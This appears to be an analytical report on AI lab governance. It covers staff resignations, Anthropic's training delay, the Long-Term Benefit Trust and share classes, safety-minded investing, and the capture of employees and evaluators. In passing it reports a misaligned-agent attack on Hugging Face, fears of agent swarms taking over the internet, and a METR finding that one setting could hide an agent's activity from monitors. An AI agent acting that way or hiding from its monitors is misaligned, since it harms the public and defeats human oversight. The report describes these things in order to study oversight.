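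The agreements limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

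SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, doubts that even full access would achieve much, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the people it is checking, and no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR's severe reviews that autumn suggest that these ties don't stop it from criticising the company. But Gyges is right about METR's power. Unlike a bank supervisor, which can order a bank to act, METR can only publish and hope that someone else acts.

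The labs have therefore come closer to keeping the promise of access than any other September commitment. Keeping it means giving up some secrecy and using some staff time, and it doesn't by itself slow them down.

### Slower training and new models

The labs kept releasing models after the September statements. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

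*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then announced a more costly change on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

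Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety work. Parekh lists two further steps. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and the law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

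A six-week delay is substantial when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On the earlier assumptions, an ordinary hire speeds up a lab by about 4.4 hours over three years, so a delay of six weeks, or 1,008 hours, cancels the effect of roughly 230 such hires. By the square-root rule, moving 100 people out of a research staff of 2,000 would slow the lab by another 2.5 per cent, or about nine days a year.

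But if Anthropic's models improve at twice their earlier pace, as METR estimated, a year with six weeks lost would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year used to.

Outsiders also can't tell how much the delay slows Anthropic's progress. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the pause was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that someone inside the company would expose it if it were fake. The embedded METR team might settle this by reporting how Anthropic used its chips between November and January.

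Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind it. One day's price proves little when a share is this volatile, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish a lab for modest caution.

### What governments did

The July signers had asked the US government to help build ways to pace AI, and by early December they had received little help. After Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the two countries agreed to share information about AI dangers. Amodei writes in his second essay that they also agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes".

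On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". They pledged internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

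The accord gave the labs another reason to admit evaluators, and OpenAI cited the accord when it admitted them. But the information-sharing and the hotline are the closest the US government has come to the international effort that staff requested, and neither would let anyone slow frontier AI development. Amodei was still outlining a possible federal law at the end of November.

### Why the executives called for a slowdown

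Amodei gave two reasons for his September essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. METR had published an investigation of the attack on 26 August, so these reasons can explain the essay's timing even if staff put no pressure on him.

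The staff statement clearly influenced his language, since he reused its title for his essay and linked to it. It is harder to show that the statement changed his mind, because he had signed it himself and was already arguing by June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that politics was moving too slowly for AI. Coxon's resignation may have led him to publish sooner, but Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response, and a plan this detailed probably took more than five days to prepare.

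Critics pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint slowdown benefits the leader because its rivals then find it harder to catch up. That could explain why a leader would call for one, but it explains poorly why a leader would delay its own model while competitors carry on. The delay also became public after Anthropic had sold its shares, too late to raise the offering price.

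OpenAI's delay of its share offering is weak evidence of caution. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported on 16 September that the company would not go public that year while it continued its safety efforts. But a week earlier, before Amodei's essay came out, Nolan had written that the timetable was already slipping towards the next year.

The executives may also have expected regulation and wanted to help write it. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had angered members of Congress, and a company that proposes its own rules may avoid worse ones. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift after the November midterm elections. Yet Amodei asked for quite strict rules, which would let testers block a model's training as well as its release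 and let states go further than federal law in most areas. A careful lab might reasonably want such rules, because they would bind its competitors too.

The incidents were probably the main cause of the training pauses, since each pause came soon after news of one. No lab is known to have paused because of a letter or resignation alone. Staff probably had more influence on when executives spoke and what they felt able to say. Altman seems to have promised access mainly because a rival had, since his promise came hours after Amodei's. So employees who influence one lab may indirectly influence others.

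Staff pressure could matter even if it contributed only modestly to Anthropic's six-week delay. If it raised the chance of that delay by 10 percentage points, it added about 100 hours of delay on average, which is as much as 23 ordinary hires combined speed up a lab over three years.

### Evaporative cooling

Every protest resignation has a downside inside an AI lab: the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, so the average worry of those who remain falls. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared groups whose doubters leave to evaporative cooling, in which the fastest molecules escape from a hot liquid and those left behind are cooler on average.

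Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. A hundred of them put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, and the other 900 put it at 5 per cent, for an average of 7.5 per cent. If half of the worried group leave, the average falls to 6.3 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind. The 50 worried employees who remain have fewer allies and may be quicker to leave. New recruits may also be less worried, if worried people hear about the resignations and don't apply.

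Coxon's description of OpenAI's staff, made two years after many of its safety researchers had left, fits this pattern. But OpenAI had also hired many people to build and sell products, which would make the average employee less worried even if no one had resigned. Several of those who left, including Leike and Schulman, went to Anthropic, so Anthropic gained some of the worried staff that OpenAI lost. That may be bad for safety overall if the least careful lab is the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

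A resignation can also make the people who stay more worried. In the example, losing one worried employee lowers the average risk estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. If her parting message raises everyone else's estimate by more than that, the average goes up. Coxon's departure may well have had this effect, since it led Hubinger and Marks to speak more bluntly in public. Quiet departures don't have it, so average worry will fall most at a company that loses its worried staff quietly, one at a time.

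### Whether only insiders can leave with effect

People outside the labs had been asking for a slowdown for years. In 2023, thousands signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no major lab paused. Coxon made similar arguments and was at the centre of a national debate within a week. He was more credible because he had worked inside two frontier labs and could describe what his colleagues believed.

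Being an insider was not enough on its own, though. The people who resigned in February were also insiders, and little followed. Coxon left after the Hugging Face attack had frightened the public, and two senior colleagues backed him. Without their support, Anthropic could more easily have portrayed him as one unhappy engineer.

People can also put pressure on a lab by refusing to join it. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this story, since he uses it to defend Anthropic's existence. But it makes sense that a lab short of researchers would listen to the ones it failed to hire.

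Someone might still take a lab job in order to resign later. Coxon's three years of work sped up his employers by perhaps four hours if he was an average researcher, and by more if he was unusually good. If his resignation caused even 1 per cent of Anthropic's six-week delay, it added ten hours of delay. But most people who leave a lab don't get the attention Coxon did, and nobody can know years ahead whether the public will be listening when they resign. This calculation is a good reason for a worried employee who is already thinking of leaving to do so publicly, but only a weak reason for an outsider to join.

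## Investing in AI labs in order to make them safer

Some people who fear AI have tried to influence the labs by funding them. They have had three aims, often at once, and each depends on different things going right.

One aim of investing in a lab is to displace investors who don't care about safety. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who backed DeepMind and Anthropic, described his philosophy in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". This works only if the founders want a limited sum, so that they take less from others when they take his money. The investor he displaces must also be one who would have pushed the lab to go faster, and must not fund a rival lab instead. The last condition is hard to meet, because a venture capitalist who misses one AI company can usually find another.

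Investors may also want a say in the lab's decisions. This requires votes, a board seat or at least a right to information, and someone willing to use these against the managers. Investors also have to keep these rights through later funding rounds, when new investors bring far more money and want rights of their own.

The third aim, which requires no influence over the lab, is to make a profit and give it to safety work. For this to succeed, the shares have to rise, the investor has to sell them while the money can still help, and the gifts have to do more good than the investment did harm.

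The second and third aims conflict, because an investor who makes a lab give up revenue also lowers the value of her own shares, which leaves her less to give away.

### What $10 million buys

When a young private company sells new shares, it gets money to spend on staff and chips, but buying shares on an exchange usually brings the company nothing. The day after Anthropic went public, its shares fell back almost to their $83 offer price, then closed at $88.91. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that none of this trading changed how much Anthropic had raised.

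A public offering is in between, because the company sells new shares but has many buyers. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, so an investor who put in $10 million supplied 8 per cent of it. Its public offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, so the same $10 million was only about 0.01 per cent of the total.

An investor who supplies 8 per cent of a funding round can ask for regular talks with the chief executive, or a board seat for someone she trusts. The founders may refuse, but they would notice if she withdrew. Someone supplying 0.01 per cent has too little leverage to get special access.

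The larger share also brings more acceleration. Suppose the founders would have needed an extra week to find another $10 million, and the lab could do nothing without it. Her money then moves the lab forward by a week, or 168 hours. By the earlier estimate, 38 ordinary hires would speed it up by the same amount over three years. If the founders could have replaced her money the same afternoon, she adds no speed, but they have little reason to offer her anything in return.

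The best case for a safety-motivated investor is that founders have plenty of other offers but prefer her money because she won't press them for quick profits. She might then gain some influence without speeding up the lab much. Tallinn's account of Anthropic is close to this case.

### Tallinn's Plan A

A board seat at a start-up gives its holder a say only until someone buys the company. Tallinn put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He was an early funder of DeepMind and sat on its board, but Google bought the company in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal but never said publicly who was on it. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had failed, after years of talks, to win more independence from Google.

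When Dario Amodei left OpenAI, Tallinn contacted him at once and later led Anthropic's $124 million funding round. Tallinn told Semafor that he liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser rather than taking one himself. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been warning about AI for years, held the seat until 2024.

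By the spring of 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised a letter that year calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign it. He complained that people at the labs were worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. He still thought Anthropic was by far the most safety-conscious lab and praised it for holding back its first Claude model. But this is weak evidence that his money changed anything, because its founders had worried about AI before they met most of their investors.

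Tallinn defended his investments in a 2025 forum exchange with Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders. He described his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had not, perhaps at a higher price. He also expects to have more to donate if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations will be most needed.

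He conceded part of the criticism, though. He thinks it is fair to question why someone who fears AI invests in it when he considers what would happen if everyone like him followed the same policy. He also can't easily sell shares in private companies, so his policy works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon. But a world in which he had refused to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. He thought the people worried about AI should have refused as a group to help another lab get started. Tallinn granted that backers known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If they did, his reputation may have sped the company up more than his money, because researchers were harder to find than capital.

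Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in work he thought increased the danger from AI. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

If Tallinn is right about the venture capitalists, his investment hardly sped Anthropic up, but he also can't claim much credit for how it behaves. His best remaining argument is the third aim. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes some of his donations, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says the fund's list of grants leaves out about half of his philanthropy. Anthropic's listing has now given its early backers a public market for their shares, more than five years after the first round.

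### A grant, a board seat and shares without votes

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gained a say in OpenAI's governance through a grant, without buying shares. In 2017 it promised OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. By OpenAI's later figures, the grant made up more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money.

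Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board when the company set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. He left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year and helped dismiss Altman in 2023. She later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors can't influence a launch they don't know about, so a board seat is much less useful without a right to information.

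FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested far more money and got far less in return. Anthropic's second round raised $580 million in 2022, and the EA Forum's page on the company lists Bankman-Fried as the round's leader and Tallinn as a participant. FTX supplied $500 million, or 86 per cent of the total, and received non-voting shares. Tallinn's argument that someone else would have provided the money is weaker here, because few investors were putting that much into AI start-ups before ChatGPT.

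FTX went bankrupt that November. In 2024 its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, to buyers that included an Abu Dhabi state fund, and put the money towards repaying FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried had planned to give much of his wealth to causes such as AI safety, but FTX collapsed before he could sell the shares. FTX's investment sped Anthropic up without giving a safety-minded investor any lasting influence or profit. It turned out to be fortunate that the shares had no voting rights, since the administrators would otherwise have sold those rights along with the shares.

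Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic's first round. The EA Forum also lists Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, among the investors in that round. Moskovitz took no board seat, but Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy while serving on Anthropic's board. In 2025 Moskovitz moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million into a nonprofit. He can't keep the profit from that stake, but the nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

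### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wanted some protection from investors of every kind. In 2023 they gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect directors but entitles it to no profits. Anthropic says the arrangements are meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, the human feedback researcher. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

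According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors by the autumn of 2026. Ordinary shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.

The Trust has rarely had its majority. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and loops notes that the chief executive can normally break a tie. If the board had split that way, Amodei could therefore have prevailed over the Trust's directors for several months, a period that included the first training pauses and his September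 essay.

The Trust has little power to block anything directly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes it as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's offering documents deny the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. It also consults the Trust about changes to its responsible scaling policy and sends it reports on a new model's dangers and safeguards. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

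No one has reported a case in which the Trust overruled Anthropic's managers. The company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 even though it consults the Trust on such changes. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, and they may have won concessions in private.

The trustees' backgrounds suggest they would hesitate to overrule managers on a technical question. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October, leaving one seat empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That seems fair, although people without careers in AI may also find it easier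 to say no to an AI company's managers.

Legal independence doesn't guarantee that such a body will get its way. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old nonprofit board with the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. After the board decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there.

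The rules for changing the Trust are partly secret. Anthropic's charter lets shareholders convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the Trust consents, but in October loops complained that the agreement governing the Trust was still unpublished. The company said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's ability to resist the company therefore depends partly on who holds the shareholders' votes, and the public offering changed who holds them.

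### Votes after the public offering

Before it went public, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before it could sell shares to the public, sets out five classes of shares.

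| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | At most 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
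| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share elects every director the Trust doesn't, so investors who used to elect one director no longer control any seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

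The company's rules also give the founders a role in choosing directors. Nasdaq doesn't require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, because the Trust controls the board, and Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

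Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust can resist the founders only while enough employees support it. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. Employees worried about safety could use that vote to side with the Trust against the founders, but employees could just as easily help the founders defeat a cautious Trust.

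The structure does protect managers who want to slow down. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not pace its progress alone. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model, and public shareholders could not stop the delay. But they would also be unable to stop the founders from speeding up.

The listing did give small investors one right. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the public interest and the company's stated mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if they hold 2 per cent of a private company, but in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. The investor with $10 million could therefore sue Anthropic's directors, although she would probably lose, because the law gives directors wide discretion in balancing these interests.

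The company's biggest business partners have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent. A revenue target gives a lab a reason to release models sooner. A safety-minded funder could in principle tie payments to security or testing instead. But Zinner reports that the company kept about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale alongside it, so the funder would need billions of dollars for its terms to matter.

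The offering made the third aim look much more promising. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. At the offer price, those pledges are worth about $112 billion. Anthropic also put shares worth about $70 billion into its Public Benefit Fund. Even a small fraction of this money would far exceed what Tallinn has given, if the donors chose to spend it on safety. But their gifts will be larger if Anthropic grows faster, so they may be reluctant to pay for campaigns to slow it down.

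### Shareholder proposals on AI

Most people can invest only in listed companies, where shareholders can ask for a vote on a proposal. At the big technology companies, the AI proposals with the most support have asked for reports, which cost little to produce. In 2024 Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Meta and Alphabet to report on misinformation created with AI. Its proposal won about 17 per cent of votes at Meta and 18 per cent at Alphabet. That December, a proposal at Microsoft from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, won about 36 per cent. It asked for a report on how the company obtains data for training AI.

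In 2025, shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rejected the AI proposals on their ballots. The proposals covered issues such as the use of outsiders' data and the effects of AI-driven advertising on human rights. Investors found it harder to get proposals to a vote in 2026, after the Securities and Exchange Commission changed its practice in November 2025.

The totals at Meta are low partly because Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes. If he opposed Arjuna's proposal, more than two-fifths of the other votes must have supported it. Alphabet's founders hold a narrow majority too, which matters more for frontier AI because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. No founder controls Amazon or Microsoft, but a proposal there needs the support of large asset managers, which usually side with management on such questions. At Anthropic, the founders could now defeat a proposal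 that every public shareholder supported.

Nobody has organised a campaign against AI shares as large as the one against fossil fuels. The usual problem with selling shares in protest is that someone else buys them. Refusing to buy new shares withholds money from a lab more directly, but other buyers were ready to pay more than the offer price for Anthropic's new shares.

Lenders and suppliers could do more by refusing to lend or supply, as some banks did when they stopped lending to coal companies. Anthropic's chip supplier Broadcom, for example, has offered to lend it $42 billion towards the rent on its computing equipment, at 9 per cent interest. But Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, so it now profits from the lab's growth as both a supplier and a shareholder, and would earn interest on any loan.

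## Capture: how labs change the people meant to change them

Premise 3, that insiders keep their own judgement while they work at a lab, fails if dependence on the company, rather than better reasons, changes their minds. A person captured in this way may sincerely believe every argument she gives for her new view.

Capture is hard to recognise because being persuaded by good arguments can look the same from outside. Suppose a researcher joins a lab believing that it should stop training if it can't show its models are safe, and three years later she defends its decision to carry on. Good arguments may have persuaded her. If so, people with no stake in the lab should find the same arguments convincing, and she should accept them when a rival lab uses them. If she excuses her own lab for dropping a pledge but condemns a competitor for doing the same, something other than the arguments probably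 changed her mind.

A whole company can also look captured because it hired people who already agreed with it. Their views before joining would then match their views now. Comparing employees' average views from one year to the next can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because hiring and resignations alone can shift the average. Someone would have to follow the same people over time.

The researcher may instead still disagree but stay quiet to save her influence for a more important dispute. In that case, her anonymous survey answers would differ from what she says in public, and she could name in advance the event that would make her speak up. If she can't name one, the company benefits from her silence as much as it would if she had been captured.

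Outsiders rarely have the records these tests need. The directors whom Engine No. 1 put on Exxon's board later backed its expansion, and outsiders can't tell whether Exxon captured them, convinced them or had their support from the start. Labs don't publish such records about their staff either, so the best measurements come from other fields.

### Evidence from lawsuits, medicine and pollution audits

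A stake can easily shift an honest opinion. In an experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995), pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to the plaintiff's side and the other to the defendant's. Each student privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for a close guess. When students knew their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. The students hadn't chosen their sides, so existing sympathies can't explain the difference, and the bonus gave them a reason to guess honestly.

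In medicine, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the product. At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about two-thirds of the company-funded ones would.

The gap was far wider in tobacco research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by people with tobacco industry ties, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, against 13 per cent of the others. Both comparisons mix capture with selection, because tobacco companies sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, and drug companies may pay for trials they expect to succeed.

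The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The true figure was 59 per cent. The economists assigned auditors to a random half of the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered.

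The hope of a future job has more mixed effects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted over a tenth more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who left for private law firms had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. The researchers found signs of leniency only in narrower groups. A safety researcher may likewise become stricter if her next employer is likely to value rigour.

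### Shares that staff have given away

Lab staff have much more at stake than Babcock's students did. They can reduce the conflict by pledging their shares to charity, but at Anthropic this creates another conflict. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half the staff take part in the company's donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each one pledged by a newer employee.

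If a long-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, her charities will therefore receive 4,000. Each $10 fall in the share price costs them $40,000, and the price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading. She no longer has a selfish reason to want a high price, but she may want one even more than before if she cares more about malaria or animal welfare than she did about a bigger house.

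Staff can't remove this conflict quickly. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, they have to judge their employer's decisions while much of their wealth depends on those decisions. This financial incentive doesn't always favour speed, though. The shares rose on the day Anthropic announced its six-week training delay.

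### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement forbidding them ever to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Departing staff also had little time to decide, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

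Daniel Kokotajlo, the former policy researcher, would not sign, though this put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Altman apologised after the report. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that leaked documents then suggested he had known, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms.

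OpenAI gave up the policy six days after Vox's first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

Most of the people OpenAI released from the agreements made no immediate public comment, so the agreements were probably not the only reason for their silence. Some spoke up later. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew and how involved he was. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

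Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and did not address them publicly until Oliver Habryka of LessWrong revealed them in July 2024. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that it barred him from mentioning that it existed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recently been removing such terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns.

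Google DeepMind still has such clauses. Two of its researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, which led British colleagues to check their own contracts and find a lifelong ban on criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of staff joined a discussion group about the ban. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the ban after people leave, and it has begun dropping the ban from new contracts but not from old ones. One employee replied that if the company can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

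A gag on former employees makes capture easier, because the people who stay hear fewer criticisms from those who have left. It isn't capture by itself, because it doesn't change the former employees' beliefs.

### Access, colleagues and the next job

Safety staff depend on their lab for models, computing power and knowledge of what the company is doing. Managers can reduce any of these without firing anyone. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence. A researcher who wants to avoid this may learn to phrase her findings gently, and may eventually stop looking for the worst ones.

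Colleagues influence each other even when no one is trying to. Jacob Coxon described a belief among Anthropic's staff that no rival would be as careful. The belief may be correct, but someone who spends every working day with people who share it will seldom hear a good argument against it.

Friendly contact seems to matter in medicine too. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) studied American doctors who had accepted a single meal, usually worth less than $20, from a drug's maker. Across four drugs, their odds of prescribing the promoted drug instead of an alternative were 18 to 118 per cent higher than those of other doctors. Some doctors may have accepted the meal because they already liked the drug.

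Career prospects put less pressure on people who criticise only one lab. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities and then joined Anthropic. Someone who says that nobody should build frontier models has fewer places to work.

### Evaluators who need to be let in

Labs decide what outside evaluators can see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model risk losing access to it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff. Evaluators and lab staff often share friends and ideas about which risks matter.

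Early evaluations inside the labs show both the value of access and its limits. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a single setting that could be changed to hide an agent's activity from the monitors entirely. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay inside labs continuously. They concede that working there for a long time could weaken evaluators' independence, and suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere regularly review the findings.

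Share ownership is also a problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many frontier AI experts own shares in the labs. It recommends that lead auditors hold none in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own its shares. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess.

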